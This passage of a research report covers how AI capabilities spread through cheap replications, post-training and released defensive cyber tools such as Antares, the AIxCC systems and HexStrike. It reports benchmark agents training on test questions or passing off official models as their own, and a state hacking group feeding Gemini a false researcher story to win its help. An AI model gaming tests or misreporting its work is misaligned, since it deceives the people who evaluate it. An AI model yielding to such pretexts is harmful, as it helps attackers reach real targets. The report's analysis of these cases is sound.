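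Cottier calls the wider process a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of datasets, smaller models, software and published details speeds up the spread of a model whose developer never released it. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and training code to itself but published many of the settings. EleutherAI used those settings and published the Pile. Meta trained OPT-175B on part of the Pile and other text, with the help of Megatron-LM, and gave researchers the weights. The published settings, the Pile and Megatron-LM each lacked GPT-3's capabilities.

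The cascade makes a small project's effect harder to estimate. Suppose the flaw-finding team keeps its weights and publishes only its checker, which finds no flaws by itself. If other people have already released a good base model and good training code, the checker may be the last part somebody needs to build a flaw-finding model. If the base models are still too weak, the checker adds no capability until a better model comes out, perhaps a year later.

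Cottier rated software tools as the most important artifacts driving a cascade, followed by the details that accumulate in research papers, with smaller models and datasets below both. He based this ranking on his own judgement and on nine models of one type, and datasets may matter more now.

### Have the bottlenecks moved?

The developers in Cottier's study had to train their models from scratch. A small team today can download a base model far better than GPT-3 and, if it is content to adapt that model, avoid what was the largest cost in 2020. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on an earlier model in the same series, gives a sense of how much training this saves. It describes initial training that began with 27 trillion tokens.

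Z.ai's next releases show how much a developer can add after that stage. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model card for *GLM-5.3* describes the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, meaning all the training that follows the initial stage. Z.ai's developer documentation for *GLM-5.3* gives the same account, and so does the launch post, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes. The model card reports these scores:

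| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (long tasks at a command line) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym (finding known security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| PostTrainBench (training other models) | 31.7 | 39.8 |

Z.ai ran most of these tests itself. The 50% improvement in coding it advertises is a rise from 23.4% to 34.5% on its own private benchmark, according to ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). Even so, these are large gains for two months' work on an unchanged base model.

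The gains came mainly from practice. GMI Cloud's *GLM-5.3 ships as the strongest coding model among open-weight labs*, which summarises the launch post, reports that over about a month Z.ai increased the number and variety of its training environments and the computing power it used on them. An environment is a task inside a working computer system with a way of scoring the result, so it is much the same as one item in an automatically scored benchmark. Some of these environments were for security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks to get better at finding flaws.

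The flaw-finding team might not have been able to do the same. Denain and Wu's figure for a year of Z.ai's research computing is over a hundred times the team's whole budget, and Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* mentions a new data centre with at least 10,000 chips. Z.ai expanded its environments and its computing power at the same time, so its scores don't show how much each contributed to the gain. GLM-5.3 is good evidence that a fixed base model can be improved a lot, but not that doing so is cheap.

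*PostTrainBench* (2026), one of the tests in the table, provides better evidence on cheap training. It gives an AI agent a small base model, one graphics processor and ten hours to make the model as good as possible at a particular task. The test uses four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and seven tasks. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, each attempt costs $30 plus the cost of running the agent.

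*TrainExplorer* (2026), a system of several agents, raised the average score of these base models from 7.5 to 39.0. The official versions, which the original developers trained to follow instructions, average 51.1. On a test of whether a model can call software tools correctly, the agents raised the score from 1.5 to 92.0, above the official versions' 85.0. A model that starts at 1.5 probably needs mostly to learn the format the test expects. On competition mathematics, the agents reached only 11.4, against 29.2 for the official versions. Ten hours on one processor can therefore be enough to teach a narrow skill close to what the base model already knows, but is much less adequate for hard reasoning.

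These agents also supply some of the expertise that was scarce in 2022. *TrainExplorer* runs on GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, so the same free model can do the engineering and be the model that is improved. It plans its experiments using a library of over 300 research papers. When its developers switched off the planning stage in a small trial on one base model, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5. This suggests that published recipes are now useful to people who would never have read them, because an agent can read and apply them.

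Somebody still has to check the agent's work. *PostTrainBench* found that agents sometimes trained on the test questions, or downloaded the official version of a model and submitted it as their own. A novice might not notice, and would end up with a model that works badly despite its high test score.

Training code is less of an obstacle than it was for EleutherAI, at least for developers with enough chips. The model card for *GLM-5* describes software that Z.ai has published for large-scale training by trial and error. A small developer is now more likely to lack good tasks with reliable scoring, and the computing power to train models on them, than training code.

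That makes datasets and checkers more important than they were in Cottier's study. GPT-3's developers could scrape their text from the internet, and Cottier put the cost of producing such a model's raw dataset at about $660,000, or 1/31 of the typical computing cost. Other developers can't scrape the team's 40,000 examples of flaws with their locations and tested repairs, because most of them did not exist in that form until the team made them. If the team keeps its weights but publishes the examples and the checker, it may be giving away what other developers would find hardest to make.

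This may not last. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, says Z.ai used AI agents to turn patterns from real work into training environments for GLM-5.3. If agents can do this reliably for security flaws, a developer with enough computing power could produce its own examples and checkers in a few weeks, so the team's release would save it only that much time.

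## How cheap were the open replications, and what did they reproduce?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and held back the full version because it worried about fake news, impersonation and abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model after nine months. Students at two universities tried to build their own before the full release.

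Connor Leahy, who helped found EleutherAI a year later, was an undergraduate in Munich and had never worked with this type of model when he made his copy of GPT-2. Writing as ConnorJL in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said it took about 200 hours of work and €600–800, plus roughly a week on a large cluster of chips that Google lent him for free. He meant to publish the weights but changed his mind after people argued with him. The copy was much worse than GPT-2, with a perplexity of 109 on one test where the original had 8.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In an *Addendum*, Leahy blamed differences in training settings, since he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. His own tests had missed the problem, partly because he had let test text into the training data.

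Two master's students at Brown University, also new to language modelling, did better. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted the code and settings of Grover, a similar model that other researchers had published, and collected their own text from web pages linked on Reddit. Their copy had perplexities close to GPT-2's on most datasets, and they published both the weights and the text. Google also donated the computing for this project, which they valued at about $50,000.

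OpenAI's own training run cost about $43,000, by a later estimate, so the students' copy was no cheaper. But the students didn't have to repeat the research that had shown OpenAI what to build. They released their weights between August and November, at most about three months before OpenAI released its own. Their text collection mattered for longer, and people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

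The price of training such a model has since fallen sharply. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, spent three hours and about $73 training a model that scored slightly above GPT-2's average on a set of 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes his comparison with the 2019 run, which cost 600 times as much. The leaderboard for nanochat, Karpathy's published training code, lists a 2.76-hour run a week later, which would cost about $66 at the same hourly rate. These runs start from scratch, with no base model or teacher model, so the $73 covers all the training that went into the model. It doesn't cover the experiments that Karpathy and many volunteers ran to find faster methods.

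### Copies that start from somebody else's model

In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how much cheaper it is to copy a model without training from scratch. The team wanted a model that follows instructions as well as text-davinci-003, which OpenAI sold access to but did not release. They used 175 human-written instructions and answers as examples and had text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the generated set in three hours for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times.

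The group published the data and recipe immediately and asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights. It reasoned that because the recipe was so simple, also releasing the data, code and weights would add little risk. This reasoning applied best to people who had the $600, LLaMA weights and OpenAI account needed to follow the recipe. The group later took down its public demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

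By January 2025, developers were trying to copy reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The usual target was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Two of the best-known copies both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

NovaSky, a team at Berkeley, trained *Sky-T1* on worked answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, another open-weight model from Alibaba. The team collected QwQ's answers to mathematics, coding and science problems, discarded those that disagreed with the known solution or failed the coding tests, and used a small OpenAI model to tidy the format. Fine-tuning on the remaining 17,000 answers took 19 hours on eight NVIDIA H100 chips and cost about $450. NovaSky published the weights, data, code and training logs.

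s1-32B was trained on even less data. Its developers collected 59,029 questions with worked answers from a Gemini reasoning model that Google offered through its paid service, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and of good quality. *s1* (2025) reports that fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The developers also used a technique called budget forcing. If the model starts to end its reasoning too soon, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and often corrects itself. This raised the score on one mathematics test from 50.0% to 56.7%.

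Each team compared its model with the starting model and with o1-preview. AIME is an American competition with 30 questions a year, MATH500 is 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Scores in % | Starting model | Copy | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| Sky-T1, MATH500 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| Sky-T1, GPQA Diamond | 45.5 | 56.8 | 75.2 |
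| s1-32B, AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 44.6 |
| s1-32B, MATH500 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 85.5 |
| s1-32B, GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 59.6 | 73.3 |

Both copies beat o1-preview at mathematics, but at science they closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the starting model and o1-preview. Scores in the table may not be comparable across the two teams, because one measured the starting model at 16.7% on AIME and the other measured it at 26.7% on the same questions.

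The cheapest project of this kind was *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, April 2025). The team started from a model with 1.5 billion weights and trained it by trial and error on public mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so they could work on two mid-range chips at $1 an hour each. Their best model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, and they say anyone can reproduce it for $9. They published the code, logs and weights.

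Tina's budget includes no teacher model, but its starting model was already distilled. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made that model by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on answers from R1, DeepSeek's large reasoning model.

| | Starting model | Teacher | Training data | Advertised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2 (2019) | None | None | Web text | $50,000 |
| Alpaca (2023) | LLaMA 7B | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 examples | Under $600 |
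| Sky-T1 (2025) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 examples | Under $450 |
| s1-32B (2025) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini reasoning model | 1,000 examples | $6 in press accounts |
| Tina (2025) | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | None directly | Public maths problems | $9 |
| nanochat (2026) | None | None | Web text | $73 |

### The full cost of s1

The $6 price for s1-32B, which Willison repeated from another blogger, covers only the final fine-tuning run and is probably too low even for that. The run used 16 H100s for 26 minutes, or 6.9 chip-hours, so $6 would mean less than $1 per chip-hour. NovaSky paid about $3 per chip-hour, and at that rate the run would cost about $20.

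A more useful comparison is with the computation in the starting model. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The 1,000 examples contain about 4.7 million tokens and the team went through them five times, so the fine-tuning took

6 × 32 billion × 23.5 million ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

The chip-hours give a second estimate. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. Over 6.9 chip-hours, this comes to 10¹⁹ operations. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, probably because such a short run doesn't use much of the chips' capacity.

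The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 series on 18 trillion tokens. It gives that number for the series as a whole, so the next line assumes that the 32-billion-weight model read all of them:

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 350,000 times the larger estimate for the fine-tuning. At 40% of peak speed, it comes to 2.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $7 million at $3 per chip-hour. These figures exclude Alibaba's failed experiments and the later training that turned the base model into one that follows instructions.

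The advertised price also leaves out some of the s1 team's own costs. If all 59,029 of Gemini's answers were as long on average as the 1,000 chosen ones, they would total 277 million tokens, or about $4,200 at the $15 per million assumed earlier for a commercial teacher. The true figure was probably lower, since the team favored difficult questions when choosing the 1,000, and those tend to have longer answers. To check whether 1,000 examples were enough, the team also trained on the full set, which took 394 chip-hours, or nearly $1,200. The work behind the $20 training run may therefore have cost a few thousand dollars in computing, excluding salaries.

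Tina's budget is easier to check because Wang and colleagues published all of it. The $9 covers training and testing the best model for someone who already knows which dataset to use and when to stop. All the paper's experiments together cost $526. That total excludes the search for good settings, because Wang and colleagues took theirs from two earlier open projects.

### Did the copies match the originals?

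After Alpaca's release, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, concluded that any company offering broad access to its model was letting competitors nearly clone it. If a court stopped competitors from selling the clone, he expected it to appear on BitTorrent instead, as The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reports.

Two months later, a group at Berkeley tested how good such clones were (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*). They fine-tuned base models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

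Automatic tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving gave a very different picture. The models did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts, the results were:

| Accuracy in % | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| After imitating ChatGPT's conversations in general | 10 | 15 |
| After imitating its answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |
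| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

The imitation models copied ChatGPT's style. They used lists where it did, wrote answers of similar length and almost always sounded authoritative, so raters who didn't check the facts preferred them. GPT-4, which Gudibande and colleagues also used as a judge, made the same mistake. Training on more conversations did not improve the imitations, but using a larger base model did, and the group concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from further imitation.

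The third row of the table matters more for defensive projects. The group made that dataset by having ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs from ten examples. Training on it closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one. The flaw-finding team's 40,000 examples are also narrow, and a strong model helped to write them, so a critique of imitation in general gives little reassurance about releasing them, especially because base models have improved so much since 2023.

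Sky-T1 and s1-32B used far better base models and were scored by automatic checks instead of raters' impressions. But mathematics competitions are small tests. Sky-T1 beat o1-preview on AIME by one problem, with 13 correct answers to 12. Its improvement over its starting model, from 5 to 13, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much luck affects test scores. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can get different questions right each time. Across 20 repeated runs on nine models, scores typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. Moving a model to a different computer could shift its AIME score by up to 8 points. The group then retested published models under the same conditions and averaged ten runs for AIME.

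Retesting did not confirm the gains reported for most of the small models trained by trial and error on top of DeepSeek's distilled model. The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. In their tests, one Open-RS model averaged 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. Wang and colleagues had measured the same Open-RS model at 43.3%.

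This casts doubt on the result for Tina, whose best model also scored 43.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues do not list Tina in their results, so its gain may be real, but there are two reasons to expect it to shrink. The AIME scores that Wang and colleagues report for the comparison models are all whole numbers of questions out of 30, which suggests one attempt per question. They also chose the best of several saved versions of Tina by its test score, which tends to favor a version that scored well by luck.

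Some gains survived retesting. DeepScaleR, trained by trial and error from the same distilled model, averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for its starting model. The group also retested a 7-billion-weight relative of s1-32B, which its makers had trained on DeepSeek's answers.

| Accuracy in % | Starting model | s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.3 | 19.0 |
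| AIME 2025 | 7.3 | 21.0 |
| MATH500 | 77.1 | 80.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 48.2 |

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked answers generally held up better than training by trial and error, including on the newer AIME questions. DeepSeek, for example, made its distilled model this way from a Qwen model that averaged 11.3% on AIME 2024. Distillation added 17 points, about twice what DeepScaleR added afterwards. The small projects that advertised the lowest prices got most of their ability from the models they started with.

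Two models can also score about the same on one benchmark and differ widely in general ability. OpenThinker2, an open project's 7-billion-weight model, averaged 53.0% on AIME 2024, close to the 52.3% of DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. But it scored 81.6% on MATH500 against DeepSeek's 94.1%, and 46.9% on OlympiadBench against 67.3%. It also did worse on those two tests than the project's previous model. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this drop to a choice of training data that suited the tests the project reported.

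Even copies of GPT-2 can differ from the original in ways that the usual measures miss. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) tries to work out why his own GPT-2-style models follow instructions less well than OpenAI's seven-year-old weights. Fixing a bug in his test changed the ranking of his own models, but OpenAI's still did better.

Sky-T1 and s1-32B learned to reason at length by imitating models that already did so, whereas OpenAI had trained o1 by trial and error. A developer who can only imitate needs a new model to imitate for each further advance. Open Reasoner Zero replicated OpenAI's method more closely, by applying trial and error to a 7-billion-weight Qwen base model that nobody had fine-tuned. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that this training raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 3.3% to 19.7%, and that the trained model usually beat Alibaba's instruction-trained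 version. It was still far weaker than o1.

### Why a thousand examples were enough

The usual explanation for s1-32B's success is that the base model could already reason and the examples taught it to do so at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the s1 experiments, calls reasoning "latent in pretrained weights". Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that Tina's training mostly adapts the format of its answers rather than changing its knowledge.

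This fits the scores. The copies caught up in mathematics, where a model can often get further by working longer and checking itself, but lagged on GPQA, where it also has to know the science. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that longer thinking helped little where the main difficulty was knowing facts. For some models, the study extended the thinking by adding "Wait" up to 12 times.

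NovaSky's failures also suggest that the gains depended on the base model. The team first trained weaker models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on the same kind of data that greatly improved a 32-billion-weight model, but saw only modest improvements. One 14-billion-weight model went from 42.6% to 46.3% on a coding test, and the smaller models often repeated themselves.

The replications depended on a $7 million model and a teacher model that cost even more. They were therefore not cheap if the question is what it takes to build such a model from nothing, or whether a laboratory's large budget buys anything that a small team could not have found on its own.

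But somebody who wants the capability doesn't have to pay what Alibaba spent training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was free to download before s1 existed and stayed free afterwards. The relevant cost for the spread of capability is how much more a recipient has to spend, given what is already available. For s1-32B, that was about $20 with the published data, or nothing with the published weights. This argument holds only for recipients who can run a model of that size, and for abilities that the base model nearly has.

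A low additional cost also limits how much any one release can matter. If $20 and 1,000 good examples are enough, other people will probably do the same soon, as they did in early 2025. Sky-T1 and s1-32B came out within weeks of each other, and Hochlehnert and colleagues list more than a dozen similar open models from those months. Sky-T1's weights added especially little, because anyone could already download its teacher, QwQ, which scored higher on AIME and MATH500. Its data and code were more useful, because they showed other developers how to train a different base model the same way.

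### Did any of them move the frontier?

None of these models was the best of its time. OpenAI had GPT-2 before anyone copied it, and it released GPT-4 the day after Alpaca came out. When Sky-T1 matched o1-preview in January 2025, OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger successor. A leading laboratory had no reason to use the copies instead of its own models.

Their methods could more plausibly have helped developers at the frontier. Budget forcing and careful selection of examples were cheap to try, and any laboratory could read about them. But o1 already improved when it had longer to think, so s1 mainly gave outsiders a simple way to get an effect that OpenAI had found first.

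Contests to train small models quickly offer better evidence that cheap projects can help larger developers. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight H100s. Nanochat took many of its improvements from this contest. The contest also produced Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Moonshot was behind the frontier, so this example shows that a cheap project helped a large follower, but not that the leaders gained anything. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, notes that AI agents had been credited with four recent speedrun contributions by April 2026. If methods found on small models keep working on large ones, a project with a tiny budget could affect the frontier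 by publishing a better training method, even though its own model is years out of date.

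## What has happened to defensive AI artifacts after release?

s1, Sky-T1 and Tina were attempts to copy a general ability, whereas a defensive project usually aims for one protective skill. Its published files could spread that skill, spread a more general ability, or go unused. In July 2026 the network equipment maker Cisco released models that do much the same job as the hypothetical team's flaw finder.

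### Antares

Cisco's Antares models look for the files in a program that contain a security flaw. The user gives the model a category of flaw from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and read-only access to the source code. The model uses terminal commands to search for suspicious terms and open files, and changes its search based on what it finds. After at most 15 commands, it submits a list of files. It doesn't write a repair or an attack.

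Cisco's models have 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Cisco released the two smaller models to people it approves as defenders. It plans to build the largest into its own products, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting*.

*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes training that started from IBM's Granite 4.0 models, which anyone can download, and used one machine with eight H100 chips. A week on such a machine costs about $4,000 at the $3 per chip-hour that NovaSky paid.

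The team first fine-tuned each Granite model on worked examples. Just over 70% of these were about reasoning on security, 15% were recordings of a model searching code through a terminal, and the rest were general research tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated all the examples except the recordings, so Antares is partly distilled from it.

The team then trained the models by trial and error on copies of real programs with known flaws. The model makes several attempts at each program, and software scores each one, mainly by comparing the submitted files with the correct ones. Training reinforces attempts that beat the average and discourages those below it. If one of four attempts scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the successful series of searches more likely. If all four score 0, there is nothing to reinforce, so the team had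 to fine-tune the models first.

To measure the result, Cisco built a test of 500 tasks drawn from 290 real code repositories. The score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of submitted files that really contain the flaw, with recall R, the share of flawed files that the model submitted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one task the flaw was in two files of a Python package. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted one of them along with a wrong file, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.5. Antares traced the code from its outer layer to the file that did the work, submitted the right two files and scored 1. Averages over all 500 tasks were much lower:

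| Average F1 | 350M | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite base model | 0.001 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.198 |
| After trial and error | 0.135 | 0.209 | 0.223 |

Fine-tuning on examples accounts for most of the gain, as it did in the cheap reasoning models. But the rise from zero exaggerates how much the models learned about security, because before training the Granite models couldn't work in this terminal set-up at all and produced useless output.

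GPT-5.5 scored 0.221 at its default setting and 0.229 at its highest effort, and GLM-5.2 scored 0.186. Semgrep, a scanner that applies fixed rules, scored 0.086. Running the whole test cost under $1 with the largest Antares model and $141 with GPT-5.5. A model that fits on a laptop came close to GPT-5.5, but none of the tools did well. On average, Antares-1B found 22% of the flawed files in each task, and only 26% of the files it submitted were flawed.

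Cisco's test also suits Cisco's models, because Antares had been trained with the same tools and the same limit of 15 commands, whereas the other models had not. Some of the other models' scores look odd. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.048, half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Set-up can greatly affect scores. Vijay and colleagues reproduce another group's figures, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.4% at finding code with one set of tools and 80% on a closely related test with another. Antares is therefore "close to GPT-5.5" under this test's rules, but perhaps not to GPT-5.5 with a good set-up.

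Every program in the test contained the kind of flaw the model was looking for. Cisco's benchmark has a second half, in which the model sees repaired code and should report that nothing is wrong, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it. Their results therefore don't show how often Antares would raise a false alarm, which matters to maintainers scanning healthy code. The models also did poorly on larger, more complex code. Antares-1B scored 0.84 on the 20 smallest repositories, but even the 3B model scored below 0.04 on the most complex quarter of the tasks.

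Vijay and colleagues found that the training had also taught skills beyond security. In one test, the model reads an ordinary bug report and identifies which files need changing. Antares-1B scored 64%, not far below the 69% of a model 14 times its size that other developers had trained specifically for this task. On a test of using unfamiliar software tools, Antares-1B scored 40.8 on tasks with several steps, up from 16.9 for its Granite base model, but its overall score rose only from 24.7 to 26.3.

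A narrow defensive project thus produced some of the general skill that AI developers want in their agents. It probably didn't advance anyone's general capability, because Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B was already free to download and scored higher on the same multi-step tasks, at 46.3.

For flaw finding, the effect of the release depends on the user's hardware. An organisation with several data-centre processors could already run GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to help defend itself during a breach. Someone with a laptop had no comparable model. Cisco says it hopes to help universities, nonprofits and public bodies. A criminal with a laptop would also benefit if he got hold of a copy, but he would get a list of files, three-quarters of them wrong, and would still have to work out the attack.

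Few people seem to have used Cisco's released models so far. The model card for Antares-350M on Cisco's Hugging Face account, fdtn-ai, showed 839 downloads in a month, compared with 410,074 for GLM-5.3. The count doesn't show who downloaded the model or whether they used it to find any flaws. They can fine-tune the released models further, but Cisco did not release its collection of flawed programs, so anyone who wants to repeat the training on a better base model has to assemble their own.

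### The AI Cyber Challenge systems

Cisco released Antares with a program for running it. Seven earlier systems came out with little packaging and had a harder time finding users.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems, which look for a flaw in software, prove it exists by producing an input that triggers it, write a repair, and check that the input no longer causes trouble. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which advised the organisers, the systems found 54 planted flaws, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws.

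All seven teams then published their code. Most of it coordinates language models made by others and conventional tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program varied inputs until it crashes. Anyone who uses the code therefore still has to pay for the language models and the computers.

More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the seven systems and judged them "largely unusable outside their original teams". Teams had written their systems for the competition's cloud, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis, the winner, needed 42 terabytes of storage and over 20 virtual machines there. Each team had also built its own version of the same supporting software. No system let users run one part separately, for instance to combine one team's flaw finder with another's repair tool.

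This verdict was a little harsh, since by Chin and colleagues' own count, three teams had released versions that ran on a single machine and a fourth had published instructions for running its system that way. Chin and colleagues changed "all seven" to "the majority" in an abstract for an August 2026 conference.

Chin and colleagues then wrote OSS-CRS, a free framework that handles the supporting work, and moved three of Atlantis's flaw-finding parts onto it. The move took one person a little over eight days. They rewrote the connections to the old cloud, dropped some secondary components and left the main methods for finding flaws nearly unchanged. They ran the result on one machine with 32 processor cores, allowing a day per program and $50 per run for language models. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. When the paper appeared, maintainers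 had fixed three of the ten and confirmed a fourth, and had not yet answered the other six reports.

Atlantis's published code already contained most of what was needed to find those bugs. Anyone could copy it for free, but it was of little use without about eight days of tedious engineering, or considerably more for someone new to the code. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) credits the discoveries made with OSS-CRS to Team Atlanta, the same group that built Atlantis.

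The same is true of nearly everything these systems are known to have found since. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* lists 25 flaws that Team Atlanta found in 16 projects with OSS-CRS, and 22 that the team 42-b3yond-6ug found in the Linux kernel and other software. A fourth-placed team found 62 in 26 projects with its system, FuzzingBrain, and maintainers have fixed 36 of those. This work is useful, but the teams could have done all of it without publishing their code, so it supports building such systems but provides little evidence about the benefit of releasing them.

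Outsiders may have used the code quietly, and a criminal who used it to find a flaw would not announce it. However, the criminal would have faced the same lack of cloud infrastructure as everyone else.

Poor packaging makes a release look safer than it is. A system may sit unused for months until somebody publishes a framework like OSS-CRS, which can make several old releases useful in quick succession. OpenSSF now hosts both OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain and wants more people to adopt them. AI also reduces the work of packaging. Zhang and colleagues report that an AI wrote over 90% of FuzzingBrain's code from its developers' instructions, and a coding agent could presumably do much of the work of moving a system off a cloud service that has shut down. If the flaw-finding team publishes its checker in a form that only the team can run, it should expect that obstacle to last for months at most.

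Packaging doesn't solve the problems of wrong repairs and unconfirmed bug reports. Diecks describes a manual review of 630 AI-written repairs in which 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. A maintainer who installs such a repair may wrongly believe that the flaw is gone. Chin and colleagues mention that curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. To avoid adding to maintainers' workload, OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund to handle the suspected real bugs from the challenge. The fund chose a security firm, Ada Logics, to reproduce each bug before reporting it to the maintainers. Woeste later put the number of suspected bugs at 27, some of which turned out not to matter for security.

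### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI, an open-source program from 2025, was ready to use from the start. It connects a language model to more than 150 existing security tools, so a user can describe a goal in ordinary words and the model will choose and run the tools. It is defensive mainly because of its intended users, not because of what it does. Paganini (2025), in *Crooks turn HexStrike AI into a weapon for fresh vulnerabilities*, describes it as an offensive tool for red teams, who attack an organisation at its request to test its defences, and for people who earn rewards by reporting flaws.

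*Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (Check Point Research, 2025) reports that within hours of HexStrike's release, criminals on the dark web were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, which many companies use to manage traffic to their networks. Some claimed that the tool greatly shortened the work. The evidence is mostly what these criminals told one another, and they have reasons to boast.

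The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025) goes further and classifies the affair as an incident in which the tool directly led to break-ins. Attackers may well have used it to break in, but Check Point's account of forum discussions doesn't establish that, and the OECD entry draws on press coverage of the same events.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a later case in which a more capable hacking group, APT31, used Google's Gemini model to plan tests of specific American targets. The group, which Google links to the Chinese government, told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out HexStrike. Google considers the story invented and disabled the group's accounts. APT31 may have been using HexStrike, or it may have mentioned a respectable-sounding tool to get Gemini to cooperate.

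These reports show that attackers noticed a published security tool quickly and probably tried it, but not how many victims it had or how many of them would have escaped without it. HexStrike contains no new model, and the tools it connects were already available, so a state-backed group could have combined them itself. The attackers with the most to gain were those who had access to a good language model and could find the tools but didn't know how to combine them.

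HexStrike is technically much simpler than Atlantis, yet it attracted attackers within hours. Most of the challenge systems still lacked outside users after half a year. This is partly because HexStrike works on live networks while the challenge systems analyse source code. But ease of use surely mattered too, and language models are making more tools easy to use. Google saw a group that was probably APT41, also from China, repeatedly give Gemini the instructions for open-source tools and ask it to explain them with examples.

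### Safety classifiers

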